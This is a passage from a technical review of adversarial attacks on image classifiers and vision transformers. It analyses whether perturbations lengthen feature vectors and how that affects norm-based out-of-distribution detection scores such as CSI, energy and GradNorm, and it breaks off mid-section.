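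Lower logits could mean shorter feature vectors, or vectors that line up less well with the class weights. Li and Li also examined the first fully connected layer, using principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the features vary along them. They compared 4,000 attacked images with 50,000 ordinary ones. The attacked images' features were less spread out along the first 500 to 700 directions and more spread out along the last 1,000 to 1,500, where some deviated by 5 or 10 standard deviations.

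The first directions carry most of the variation, so the shrinking there could easily outweigh the growth elsewhere. If they account for 90% of the variance, and the spread along them falls by 20% while the spread along the rest rises by 20%, the average squared distance from the average feature vector falls to 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 1.44 = 0.72 of its old value. But the norm is the distance from zero, so the experiment suggests that the norm shrinks but doesn't establish it.

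An attack that stopped at the decision boundary, where the two leading logits are equal, would need even less activation for the wrong class. The attack on VGG reached 90% confidence, well past the boundary. The iterative attacks in *The Odds are Odd* also went well past it, leaving the attacked images slightly further from the boundary than the natural images had been. Findings from such attacks may not apply to attacks that stop at the boundary.

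### Vision transformers and self-supervised encoders

Large transformers complicate the question because a single activation can determine a vector's norm almost alone. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali et al., 2026) describes activations that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. There are usually fewer than ten of them, they hardly depend on the input, and they tend to shrink in the last few layers. If one entry is 300 and the other 1,023 are around 1, the norm is about 302, compared with about 32 without the large entry.

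Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, tracked the largest absolute activation at each layer of three large vision transformers. They used PGD with 30 steps and a budget of 8/255. An image-quality limit also kept the root-mean-square change below about 2.6 brightness levels. The attack lowered the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked features, without using a label.

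The attack greatly reduced the largest activations in DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder, and in OpenCLIP, which learns from images and their captions. In DeiT-III, a transformer trained on labels, they rose slightly, mostly in the last few layers. A strong attack can therefore push the largest activation in either direction, but the comparison used only one image and its attacked copy, which is too little to establish a tendency for any of the three models.

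A fall in the largest activation almost certainly reduces the norm of the vector that contains it. But that vector may belong to one image patch in a middle layer, so a detector that uses the final, normalised features might not be affected by the change.

The direction of the change in DINOv2 and OpenCLIP fits an experiment by Fahradyan and colleagues. When they set the four largest activations of a small vision transformer to zero, the share of predictions that an attack left unchanged fell from 39.8% to 21.9%. Zeroing four random activations lowered it only to 38.8%. Large activations seem to stabilise these networks, so an attacker may gain by removing them. However, the experiment compared an intact network with one whose activations had been zeroed, not a clean image with its attacked copy.

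Attacks also change which neurons respond most. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) measures what share of the most active neurons at each layer of a vision transformer, for instance the top 1%, are in that group only under attack. The share was small in the first three layers, reached 30–40% in the middle ones and dropped again in the last one or two. The top 1% contains the same number of neurons for every image, so this share measures how many neurons are replaced and doesn't show whether the feature norm increases.

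### After adversarial training

Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, brings the activation pattern under attack closer to the pattern on clean images. Yan and colleagues repeated their comparison on a ResNet-18 trained this way, which classified 46.6% of attacked images correctly. Under attack, the channels that support the true class were more active than in the ordinary network, and those that count against it were less active.

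The match was incomplete, because roughly 150 channels near the bottom of the ranking still responded much more strongly to attacked images than to clean ones. Adding a mask that suppresses such channels raised accuracy under attack to 49.9%.

The pattern also varied by class. The network classified 69.0% of attacked automobiles correctly but only 16.7% of attacked cats. For automobiles, the most active channels were largely the ones with the greatest weights, while for cats they ranked between about 26th and 125th by weight.

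Pulfer and colleagues found a similar return towards normal in transformers. Their defence leaves the model's weights unchanged and appends ten learned vectors to its input, trained so that attacked features point in the same direction as clean ones. In DINOv2, the attack had lowered the largest activations, and the defence brought them back up to their usual level. In OpenCLIP, it seemed to push them even higher. Adversarial training in the ResNet-18, by contrast, lowered the channels that the attack had raised.

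If attacked and clean activations become more alike, their norms should also become more alike. None of these experiments tested this, so it remains a plausible guess.

### How far "tend to" can go

| Setting and attack | Quantity | Change under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues: small MNIST network, FGSM | Normalised size of the representation, every layer | Larger; plotted without figures |
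| *The Odds are Odd*: iterative attacks | Distance the features move | Much greater than under noise of similar size |
| Yan and colleagues: CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, 20-step PGD | Scaled channel activations, penultimate layer | Up in channels that count against the true class; overall size unknown |
| Gorton and Lewis: ImageNet ResNet18, last stage | Number of active features | 1.02× with FGSM, 2.79× with PGD |
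| Li and Li: ImageNet VGG, penalised perturbation | Classes with a logit above 20 | Down from about 1 to 0.01 per image |
| Li and Li: same attack, first fully connected layer | Spread of the features | Down in the leading directions, up in the last ones |
| Pulfer and colleagues: DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, 30-step PGD on the features | Largest activation, one image | Much lower |
| Pulfer and colleagues: DeiT-III, same attack | Largest activation, one image | Slightly higher |

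Only the MNIST experiment measures the size of the representation itself, and it used the weaker attack on a network far smaller than those in normal use. For ResNets attacked with PGD, an increase is a reasonable guess, especially given the jump in the number of active features, but the published measurements are also consistent with no change or a decrease. There is no good basis for expecting an increase in transformers or self-supervised encoders. Overall, there is good evidence that adversarial perturbations can increase feature norms, but the claim that they tend to do so is a hypothesis about convolutional classifiers and attacks that use their full budget.

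Testing this would take little compute. The experiment would measure ‖h‖ at the penultimate layer for clean images and for the same images after FGSM, PGD, a minimal attack and random noise of equal size, then report the share of images whose norm went up.

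## What makes the norm grow under attack?

An attack can move the feature vector far because its gradients follow the directions that the network's layers amplify. But this movement increases the norm only if it adds more to the vector than it cancels, and a label attack starts by cancelling the evidence for the correct class. The final norm therefore depends on how far the attack continues after the label changes and how many other channels it activates along the way. Algebra and several experiments support the claim that attacks can move the vector far. The claim about the norm comes from algebra and toy examples, and the measurements supporting it are mostly indirect.

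### Many small changes to one unit

Goodfellow and colleagues argue from linearity that changing each input value by ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, raises a unit's weighted sum w · x by ε × Σᵢ |wᵢ|. Suppose the image has 3,072 values, every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02, and ε is 8/255. The sum rises by 1.93. If the attacker picked the signs at random, the shift would average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.035. Matching the weights' signs therefore shifts the sum by about 55 (√3,072) times that standard deviation.

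The attacker can also push the sum down. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives 2|w · x| / Σᵢ|wᵢ| as the change per pixel that reverses a sum's sign and keeps its size. In the example, a change of about 7.5 brightness levels per pixel takes the unit from 0.9 to −0.9, and a ReLU then sets it to zero. The attacker can therefore use the same budget to raise an active unit or turn it off.

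The same perturbation affects every unit in a layer. Suppose 100 units have weights of this size with unrelated signs. A perturbation aimed at one unit moves the other 99 only about as much as noise would, and the total displacement of the layer is about 2.0. A perturbation aimed at all 100 raises each by only about 0.15, because changing most pixels raises some units and lowers others, but the total displacement is still about 1.6. An attack can therefore spread small changes over many units without greatly reducing the total displacement.

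None of this requires a trained network. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a gradient step produces adversarial examples in fully connected networks with two or more layers and random weights. The attacker's advantage comes from knowing the weights, whether or not they were trained.

### Gradients follow the weights

In a deep network, the Jacobian matrix J plays the role of the single unit's weights. It tells how much each output changes when each pixel changes slightly. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, write it for a ReLU network as

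J = W_L Φ_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ Φ₁ W₁

Each W is a layer's weight matrix. Each Φ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. A perturbation δ changes the output by exactly J δ as long as no unit switches on or off. If the product stops at the penultimate layer, J δ is the change in the feature vector.

Backpropagation, the usual method for computing gradients, runs through the same matrices in reverse. The gradient with respect to the pixels is Jᵀ g, where g is the gradient with respect to the features. This is a weighted sum of the rows of J, so it lies entirely in the row space, the set of all such sums. For a penultimate layer with 512 units, the row space has at most 512 dimensions, while the pixel space has 3,072. On average, a random perturbation therefore has at most a sixth of its squared length in the row space, and the rest has no first-order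 effect on the features.

FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the gradient, which takes the step partly out of the row space. The step is still fairly well aligned with the gradient. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, the cosine between the gradient and its signs is about 0.8.

Inside the row space, the gradient also gives more weight to the directions that the network stretches most, which are those with the largest singular values of J. Suppose a layer multiplies one input direction by 10 and 99 others by 0.1. A random perturbation of length 1 moves the output by about 1. Now let the loss depend equally on all 100 outputs. The gradient points almost entirely along the first direction, because the backward pass multiplies the first entry of the loss gradient by 10 and the others by 0.1. A step of length 1 along the gradient moves the output by almost 10.

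Repeating such steps resembles the power method, which finds the direction a matrix amplifies most by multiplying repeatedly by the matrix and its transpose. Roth and colleagues prove that the two match when the attack maximises the distance between the clean and attacked logits. Label attacks usually maximise cross-entropy instead, so for them the match is only approximate. In Roth and colleagues' experiments, adversarial perturbations lined up with the Jacobian's dominant singular vectors, and adversarial training reduced the singular values and made networks more linear around the data. Ordinary networks are less linear, so the Jacobian describes them less well, especially when the attack budget is large enough to switch many units on or off.

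Natural unfamiliar images are produced without using the network's weights, and their features tend not to align with the directions the weights amplify. Kang and colleagues suggest that the features of images attacked with FGSM do align with them. The algebra supports only part of this suggestion, because it guarantees that the perturbation follows the weights but not that the attacked image's complete feature vector does.

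The amplified directions can also be ones that familiar images don't use. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies data that lie in a linear subspace of the input space. Without weight decay, training only adds combinations of training inputs to the first layer's weights, so the weights' components outside that subspace keep their random starting values. The proof builds a perturbation entirely from these components and shows that it reverses the output by raising units that count against the current class without raising those that count for it.

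The row-space argument explains why attacks move features further than noise does. It doesn't show whether the move adds to the existing feature vector or cancels part of it, because a row space that contains a direction also contains the opposite direction.

### When a long move makes a longer vector

Write Δ again for the attacked feature vector minus the clean one. Since ‖h + Δ‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h · Δ + ‖Δ‖², the norm grows exactly when

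‖Δ‖² > −2 h · Δ

If φ is the angle between h and Δ, the same condition is ‖Δ‖ > −2 ‖h‖ cos φ. At 120°, Δ must be longer than h, and at 180° it must be more than twice as long. In a layer with 512 units, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to h, with a typical cosine of about ±0.044. Even with a typical negative cosine, a random move makes the vector longer if its length is more than about 9% of the length of h.

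A label attack moves the features in a direction that lowers the correct class's logit, raises a wrong one, or does both. In a ReLU layer, where no entry of h is negative, h · Δ can be negative only if channels that were active in the clean image decrease. Raising an inactive channel adds to ‖Δ‖² without changing h · Δ, so an attack that promotes a wrong class only through inactive channels always increases the norm.

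Attacks both suppress the correct class and promote a wrong one, in proportions that vary across the image. In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) removed the perturbation from attacked ImageNet images one small region at a time. They classed a region's perturbation as suppression if removing it raised the correct class's logit at least twice as much as it lowered the wrong class's, as promotion if the reverse held, and as balanced otherwise. In an attack that changed the prediction from badger to computer, most regions promoted "computer". In another, which changed it from Japanese spaniel to bullfrog, the perturbation suppressed "Japanese spaniel" at the dog's face and promoted "bullfrog" elsewhere.

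Xu and colleagues measured logits, so their ratio doesn't give h · Δ directly. A logit can fall because the channels that support it weaken, which shortens the feature vector, or because the channels that oppose it grow, which lengthens the vector.

### Two classes and 400 other channels

A small example shows how the norm can fall and then rise during one attack. One channel supports the correct class and another supports the wrong one, with class weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and no biases. The clean image has the features (10, 0). The attack first moves them to (5, 5), where the two logits are equal, and then to (0, 14).

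At the boundary, Δ is (−5, 5). The cross term 2 h · Δ is −100 and ‖Δ‖² is 50, so the squared norm falls from 100 to 50. At the end, Δ is (−10, 14). The cross term is −200 and ‖Δ‖² is 296, so the squared norm rises to 196.

However, the penultimate layer usually has hundreds of channels. If 400 other channels have zero activation in the clean image and the attack raises each to 0.5, together they add 400 × 0.25 = 100 to the squared norm.

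| Position | Two class channels | Norm if the other channels stay silent | Norm if the attack raises 400 others to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (10, 0) | 10 | 10 (not yet raised) |
| Decision boundary | (5, 5) | 7.1 | 12.2 |
| Past the boundary | (0, 14) | 14 | 17.2 |

The weak channels reverse the result at the boundary, although each reaches only a twentieth of the clean image's main activation. Raising them to 0.36 would have been enough. The reversal happens because they rise between the clean image and the boundary. If they had been at 0.5 in the clean image too, its norm would have been 14.1, larger than the boundary point's 12.2.

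The shortening at the boundary is not a peculiarity of these numbers. Without biases, the boundary between two classes is a flat surface through the origin, and (5, 5) is the point on it closest to (10, 0). Moving straight towards such a surface always shortens the vector:

‖h at the boundary‖² = ‖h‖² − ‖Δ‖²

An attack that moves the features straight at the boundary must continue straight past it for the same distance again, here to (0, 10), before the norm returns to its original value, and must go further still to exceed it. Real attacks minimise or limit the change in pixels, so the path of the features may bend, and the other channels may rise well before the features reach the boundary.

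### Why PGD continues past the boundary

PGD maximises the loss, so it does not automatically stop when the label changes. For two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(wrong logit − correct logit)). In the example, the loss is 0.69 at the boundary and about 14 at (0, 14). Doubling that vector to (0, 28) raises the loss to about 28 without changing the prediction.

For the clean image, length has the opposite effect. Halving the vector from (10, 0) to (5, 0) doesn't change the prediction but raises the loss from 0.00005 to 0.007. The attack can therefore increase the loss by shortening the vector before the predicted label changes and by lengthening it afterwards.

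A formula by Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, makes the reversal explicit. They assume that one wrong class k dominates the attack. Let θ be the angle between the feature vector and w_y − w_k, the correct class's weights minus the wrong one's. Each attack step then follows approximately

−∇(‖h‖ cos θ) = −cos θ ∇‖h‖ − ‖h‖ ∇cos θ

where the gradients are with respect to the pixels. The second part turns the vector towards the wrong class. The first part changes its length. Before the boundary, cos θ is positive, so this part pushes the norm down. Past the boundary, cos θ is negative and the push is upwards.

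Pang and colleagues consider the length part wasted effort, since changing only the length of the feature vector can't change the label when the classifier has no biases. They remove it by dividing the features by their norm before computing the loss, and report that attacks then succeed in fewer steps. This loss doesn't directly favor longer vectors, though the attack may still lengthen them as a side effect.

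The formula is a poor fit for the one direct measurement of norms under attack. Kang and colleagues found larger representations under FGSM, even though FGSM takes its single step from the clean image, where the length part points downwards for any correctly classified input. The step may have been large enough for ‖Δ‖² to outweigh the negative cross term, or it may have brightened the mostly black digits. PGD's overshooting can't explain the result, because FGSM takes only one step.

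Overshoot in attacks with many steps is well documented, at least in the logits. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) tracked 1,000 adversarial examples on a ResNet-50, using iterated FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on differences between logits. The softmax confidence reached 100% after a few iterations, while the top logit kept rising.

A logit can rise without the feature norm ‖h‖ growing if the feature vector aligns more closely with the class weights. But if the class weights have length 1 and there are no biases, no logit can exceed ‖h‖. For example, a clean vector with a norm of 40 and a cosine of 0.5 with its class weights has a logit of 20. With perfect alignment, an attacked vector could reach a logit of 30 with a norm of only 30, which is less than the clean norm. A logit of 100, however, requires a norm of at least 100.

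*How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) produced top logits of roughly 100, 500 and 4,000, beyond those of any natural image, by continuing to optimise. A rise from 20 to 4,000 could come from the angle alone only if the clean cosine had been 0.005 or less, so in extreme cases like this the norm has almost certainly grown. A small pixel budget may stop PGD long before that, so ordinary attacks may have a much smaller effect.

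The same work describes attacks that raise the logits of several wrong classes together. If two logits are both 500 and the others are far lower, each of the two classes gets a probability of about 50%. The prediction looks uncertain, but the feature vector must have a very large norm to produce such logits.

### Attacks that stop early

Some attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so they need not go far past the decision boundary. DeepFool, for example, searches for the nearest boundary. Penalising the perturbation's size, as in the attack on VGG, also discourages going further than necessary.

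If a minimal attack moved the features straight toward the boundary, it would shorten the vector, as in the step from (10, 0) to (5, 5). But the smallest change in pixels needn't produce the smallest change in features. The perturbation could raise hundreds of weak channels because they are easy to move, which could increase the norm even without overshooting the boundary. The algebra is therefore a reason to expect smaller norms from minimal attacks, but it doesn't guarantee them.

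An attack that stops at the boundary also leaves the image where the network may be more sensitive. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) compared the size of the Jacobian at ordinary images and at images perturbed by DeepFool. In an ordinarily trained network, the Jacobian was significantly larger at the perturbed images. After adversarial training, the two values were almost equal, at 0.141 and 0.143. So in the ordinary network, a few more steps from the boundary could move the output further than the same steps from the clean image. This may be one reason attacks that continue past the boundary overshoot so far, although the experiment didn't track feature vectors.

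An attack can also end with low confidence without searching for the minimum. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, made perturbations that each work on many images. As they increased the size of one perturbation on an example image, the top class's probability dropped until it was about equal to the second's, which looks more like (5, 5) than (0, 14).

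### Superposition and the weakly active channels

So far, the 400 weak channels are an assumption. Superposition could explain why attacks might activate so many. Suppose h is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular, and features whose directions overlap interfere with one another.

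Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the interference as a sum. Let vⱼ be the direction of feature j, with length 1, and aⱼ its strength. Reading out feature j gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

On natural images most of the strengths are zero, so the sum stays small. An attacker can choose features whose contributions to the sum all have the same sign. Suppose 400 features each overlap with the "truck" direction by 0.05, and the attack activates each at a strength of 0.5. The readout for "truck" rises by 400 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 10, as much as a strong truck feature would contribute, even though the truck feature is absent.

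Researchers can control superposition directly in toy models. Gorton and Lewis trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was present, because rarer features lead to more superposition. Across 30 models, those with more superposition were more vulnerable to small perturbations, except for a dip where features came in opposite pairs.

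Adversarial training, in turn, reduced superposition. In the two models that Gorton and Lewis compared, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary model as in the robust one. In the ordinary model, clean inputs activated few interfering features, while attacked inputs activated many. For an ImageNet ResNet18, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, and only indirectly. The evidence was that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the robust networks' activations more accurately.

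Stevinson and colleagues predicted the perturbations themselves. Their simplest model passes the input through a narrow linear layer with weights W_e and then computes the class scores. The perturbation of fixed Euclidean length that best moves an input from class j to class k is proportional to

W_eᵀ (w_k − w_j)

The row-space argument applies directly here, since the predicted direction is a combination of the rows of W_e. The direction PGD found had a cosine similarity with the predicted one of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random directions. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

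Stevinson and colleagues then put narrow layers before the class scores of vision transformers. When an attack changed a prediction from truck to car, it also lowered the horse score and raised the ship score. They correlated these side effects with the overlaps between class weights, excluding the original and target classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a 2-dimensional layer and only 0.16 with a 10-dimensional one. Clean accuracy fell from 89.3% to 58.7% with the narrower layer, so the strongest correlation occurred in a poor classifier. But strong weight decay, without a narrow layer, also compressed the features into fewer dimensions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

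These experiments make superposition a credible cause of adversarial vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues claim that it is sufficient, not that it is necessary. For norms, the evidence is weaker, because the squared norm contains the overlaps too:

‖h‖² = Σᵢ aᵢ² + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

Negative overlaps between features reduce the norm. In the truck example, the 400 active features add up to 10 along the truck direction. If their remaining components are all perpendicular to each other, the sum of the features has a norm of 14.1. If those components cancel in pairs, the norm is only 10, even though the number of active features and the evidence for "truck" are the same.

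A single feature could also make many channels weakly active. For example, a feature with a strength of 10 spread evenly over 400 channels puts 0.5 into each.

The linear model even predicts that the hidden vector gets shorter at first. If W_e amplifies all the hidden directions equally, the predicted attack moves the vector along w_k − w_j, straight towards the boundary between the two classes. The vector shrinks until it reaches the boundary and regains its original length only at twice that distance. Superposition can explain which directions are easy to attack and why unrelated features respond, but the norm would grow only if the attack moved the vector even further or if its side effects added up instead of cancelling.

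### Perturbations designed to raise activations

A more direct way to study the link between activation and misclassification is to raise activations on purpose. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) does this to make a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a network on many images. It needs no images at all. The method feeds the pattern δ to the network alone, and adjusts it to minimise

−log( l₁(δ) × l₂(δ) × … × l_K(δ) )

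where l_i is the average activation at convolutional layer i. The pattern has to stay within a pixel budget. Because the averages are multiplied, one silent layer spoils the result. Averages of 2 and 2 give a product of 4, but 4 and 0 give zero. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), a survey, describes the idea as raising activations at every layer until they lead to misclassification.

The method's success supports the claim that excess activation can cause errors, but it doesn't follow that attacks on the label lengthen the feature vector. The method also maximises the response to the pattern alone. Adding the pattern to a photograph can switch off units that the photograph had activated, so the norm for the combined image could still fall. The objective also uses average activations in the convolutional layers, not the Euclidean norm at the penultimate layer.

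Raising activations doesn't seem to be the most effective way to fool a network either. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) reports that universal perturbations from a network trained to generate them consistently outperformed the activation-maximising ones on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If larger feature norms were the main cause of misclassification, the activation-maximising attack should have done better.

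Khrulkov and Oseledets instead looked for the pattern that moves a chosen hidden layer as far as possible. They computed it from the layer's Jacobian on 64 images and tested it on 50,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 10 brightness levels. The singular value below is the layer's displacement per unit of budget, measured in a norm close to the largest single entry.

| Network and layer | Singular value | Images with a changed label |
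|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, second pooling layer | 785 | 60% |
| VGG-19, first convolution of block 3 | 1,275 | 33% |
| VGG-19, third convolution of block 3 | 3,064 | 52% |
| ResNet50, first convolution | 60 | 44% |
| ResNet50, last block (bn5a) | 139 | 34% |

Perturbations along the directions a layer amplifies make effective attacks, as the row-space argument predicts. But within each network, the layer with the larger displacement was often not the one whose attack fooled the network most. Singular values are also hard to compare between layers of different sizes.

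*Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024) attacked self-supervised encoders by using PGD to maximise the feature displacement ‖Δ‖ for each image separately, with a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps. The attack reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a linear classifier on the features of a small DINOv2 model from 94% to 1%. However, a large displacement does not determine how the norm changes. If an encoder gave every feature vector the same length, the furthest point from a feature vector h would be −h, so even the largest possible displacement would leave the norm unchanged.

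For universal perturbations, the sign of the pattern offers a test that would separate displacement from length. A singular vector and its negative are equally good solutions, because J δ and J(−δ) have the same length. To first order, one moves the features by Δ and the other by −Δ, and the identity gives

‖h + Δ‖² + ‖h − Δ‖² = 2‖h‖² + 2‖Δ‖²

At least one of the two patterns must therefore lengthen the feature vector h, and if the displacement is small compared with h, the other will usually shorten it. If both patterns fool the network equally often, the attack works through the displacement, and the longer norm is a by-product. If the pattern that lengthens h succeeds much more often, longer features help the attack.

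## How does a larger norm mislead an out-of-distribution score?

A longer feature vector can cause a detector to err, depending on how the detector's score uses the norm. If the score is the norm alone, it rises whenever the norm does. Most norm-based scores multiply the norm by another quantity, which may fall as the norm rises. Scores that measure distance from the training data usually fall as the vector gets longer, so they make the opposite errors.

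### The bare norm and the CSI score

The simplest score is the norm itself:

S(h) = ‖h‖

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Subspace Projection of High-Dimensional Features* (Zhu and He, 2024) uses the norm of the output of a network's first fully connected layer as a score. Any perturbation that lengthens this vector raises the score, regardless of direction. Yu and colleagues use a variant, the feature-map norm, and acknowledge that adversarial attacks and unrecognisable images can also activate a network's filters.

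The CSI score of Tack and colleagues multiplies the norm by the largest cosine similarity to any training vector tₘ:

S(h) = maxₘ cos(tₘ, h) × ‖h‖

It looks as though doubling the norm must double the score, and it does if the direction of h stays the same. But the cosine has ‖h‖ in its denominator, so the norm cancels:

cos(t, h) × ‖h‖ = (t · h) / (‖t‖ ‖h‖) × ‖h‖ = h · (t / ‖t‖)

The norm of h times its cosine with the training direction t is the projection of h on t, or how far h extends along t. If an attack adds Δ at a right angle to t, the norm rises and the cosine falls by the same factor, so the projection stays the same. If Δ points along t, the projection rises by the full length of Δ.

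CSI uses the largest projection of h onto any training vector. Growth at a right angle to the best-matching vector can't lower the score, but it can raise it if h's projection onto another training vector becomes larger. How often this happens depends partly on how many directions the detector stores. Tack and colleagues replaced the training vectors with 1% as many cluster centres and lost almost no accuracy. With 50 centres and 512 features, at least 462 dimensions would be at right angles to every stored direction, so growth in those dimensions wouldn't change the score.

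The full score also adds up the results for rotated copies of the image, each divided by the average training norm for that rotation, and includes a term from a classifier that guesses the rotation. A perturbation designed only for the upright image may not lengthen the feature vectors of the rotated copies. If four orientations contributed equally and the attack doubled one contribution, the sum would rise by only 25%.

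*Cluster-aware Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Out-of-distribution Detection* (Chen, Gui and Fan, 2023) reprints the CSI formula with the norm of the training vector in place of the norm of the test vector, h. This is probably a slip, but anyone who copies the formula will get a score that depends only on the direction of h, not its length.

### Five positions of one feature vector

The two-class vectors from the last section show when the three quantities disagree. The training vectors and the class weights lie along the two class channels. In each row, the projection and the cosine are measured against the nearest training direction.

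| Position of the feature vector | Norm | Projection | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image, (10, 0) | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Decision boundary, (5, 5) | 7.1 | 5 | 0.71 |
| Decision boundary, 400 other channels at 0.5 | 12.2 | 5 | 0.41 |
| Past the boundary, (0, 14), 400 other channels at 0.5 | 17.2 | 14 | 0.81 |
| Past the boundary, (0, 14) | 14 | 14 | 1.00 |

When the attack stops at the boundary and raises the extra channels, only the bare norm makes the attacked image look more familiar than the clean one. The projection falls by half and the cosine by more than half. When the attack overshoots the boundary and also raises the extra channels, the projection makes the attacked image look more familiar too, and only the cosine still falls. When it overshoots without activating the other channels, all three scores fail. The cosine is 1.00, as it is for the clean image, because the vector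 points exactly along the wrong class's training direction.

A product of norm and cosine rises under a simple condition. Write c for the cosine before the attack and c′ for the cosine after it, both positive. Then the score goes up exactly when

‖h′‖ / ‖h‖ > c / c′

For the score to rise, the norm must grow by a larger factor than the cosine shrinks. At the boundary with the extra channels, the norm grows by a factor of 1.22 but the cosine shrinks by a factor of 2.45, so the score falls. Past the boundary, the norm grows by a factor of 1.72 and the cosine shrinks by a factor of only 1.23, so the score rises.

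A higher score causes an error only if it changes the detector's decision. Suppose the threshold is 8 and an out-of-distribution image has a norm of 6 and a cosine of 0.5, so its score is 6 × 0.5 = 3. At the same cosine, the attacker needs a norm of 16 to reach the threshold. If the attack also turns the vector to a cosine of 0.8, a norm of 10 is enough.

### Logits, energy and stored class centres

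Several common scores are inner products or combinations of them. Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, define three of these as outlier scores. With the signs flipped, they are:

- Maximum logit: maxₖ zₖ
- Energy score: log Σₖ exp(zₖ)
- Simplified Hopfield energy: μ_y · h, where μ_y is a stored centre for the predicted class y

Since zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ, the maximum logit equals the projection column of the table if the class weights have length 1 and the biases are zero. The energy score is a smooth version of the maximum logit and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of classes. The energy score is 5.7 at the boundary and 14 beyond the boundary. The Hopfield score is the projection times the length of the stored centre.

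Like CSI, these scores are protected against growth at right angles, and the logit scores may be better protected. Ten class-weight vectors span at most ten dimensions, so in a layer with 512 features, growth in the remaining 502 or more dimensions doesn't change any logit.

A label attack doesn't push the features in those dimensions, though. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to h is

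Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) wₖ

where pₖ is the predicted probability and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This is a weighted sum of the class weights, so the attack tries to push the features along the same directions that determine the logits. Growth elsewhere is a side effect of how the earlier layers respond.

Botschen and colleagues also explain why the energy score is supposed to detect unfamiliar inputs. A classifier can be read as a model of the data in which an input's probability density is proportional to the exponential of its energy score. Doubling the clean vector from (10, 0) to (20, 0) then multiplies the image's density by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, even though the vector's direction and the predicted class stay the same. Stronger features don't make real images of a class more typical without limit, so a high density in this model may only reflect a long vector.

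The softmax score can't exceed 1, but the energy score has no such ceiling.

Botschen and colleagues took artificial outliers from a generative model trained on CIFAR-100 and perturbed them with one FGSM-style step that directly raised the energy score. With ε = 0.1, the distribution of scores moved much closer to that of real CIFAR-100 images, although the perturbed images still didn't resemble real ones. The researchers measured energy, not feature norms, so the feature vectors may have grown longer, turned towards the class weights, or both.

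### GradNorm multiplies length by confidence

GradNorm, which Huang, Geng and Li (2021) proposed in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, scores an image by the size of a gradient:

S(x) = ‖ ∂ D(u ‖ p) / ∂W ‖₁

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much the network's softmax probabilities p differ from the uniform distribution u. W contains the weights of the last layer. A confident prediction is far from uniform, so familiar images should produce larger gradients.

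For the weight that connects feature i to class k, with C classes, the chain rule gives the derivative (pₖ − 1/C) hᵢ. Adding up the absolute values over all features and classes splits the score into two factors:

S = Σᵢ |hᵢ| × Σₖ |pₖ − 1/C| = ‖h‖₁ × V

Huang and colleagues describe the same split into a feature term and an output term, V, which depends only on the class probabilities. Unlike the cosine in CSI, V isn't divided by ‖h‖, so it doesn't fall when the vector grows in an irrelevant direction.

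In the two-class example, if the clean image's 400 other channels rise to 0.5 and its class channels don't change, the logits, probabilities and CSI score stay the same. But GradNorm rises from 10 to 210, because the extra channels add 400 × 0.5 = 200 to the L1 norm. In a real clean image, many of those channels would already be active, so the relative increase would be smaller.

Using the L1 norm makes this worse, since the same change raises the Euclidean norm only from 10 to 14.1. Huang and colleagues found that the L1 norm detected out-of-distribution images best on all four of their test datasets. They suggest this is because it weighs all dimensions equally, while higher-order norms emphasise the largest entries. That equal weighting would also make GradNorm sensitive to an attack that spreads weak activity over many channels.

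V offers some protection when there are few classes. With two classes, both probabilities are 50% at the decision boundary, so V and the whole score are zero. With 1,000 classes, this protection almost disappears, because V is 1.998 when one class has all the probability and 1.996 when two classes share it equally. Even when an ImageNet classifier is undecided between two classes, GradNorm therefore depends almost entirely on the L1 norm.

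### NNGuide adds an angular penalty

NNGuide is a score designed to stop classifiers from being overconfident about inputs far from the training data. Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, multiply a base score by the similarity of h to its nearest training vectors:

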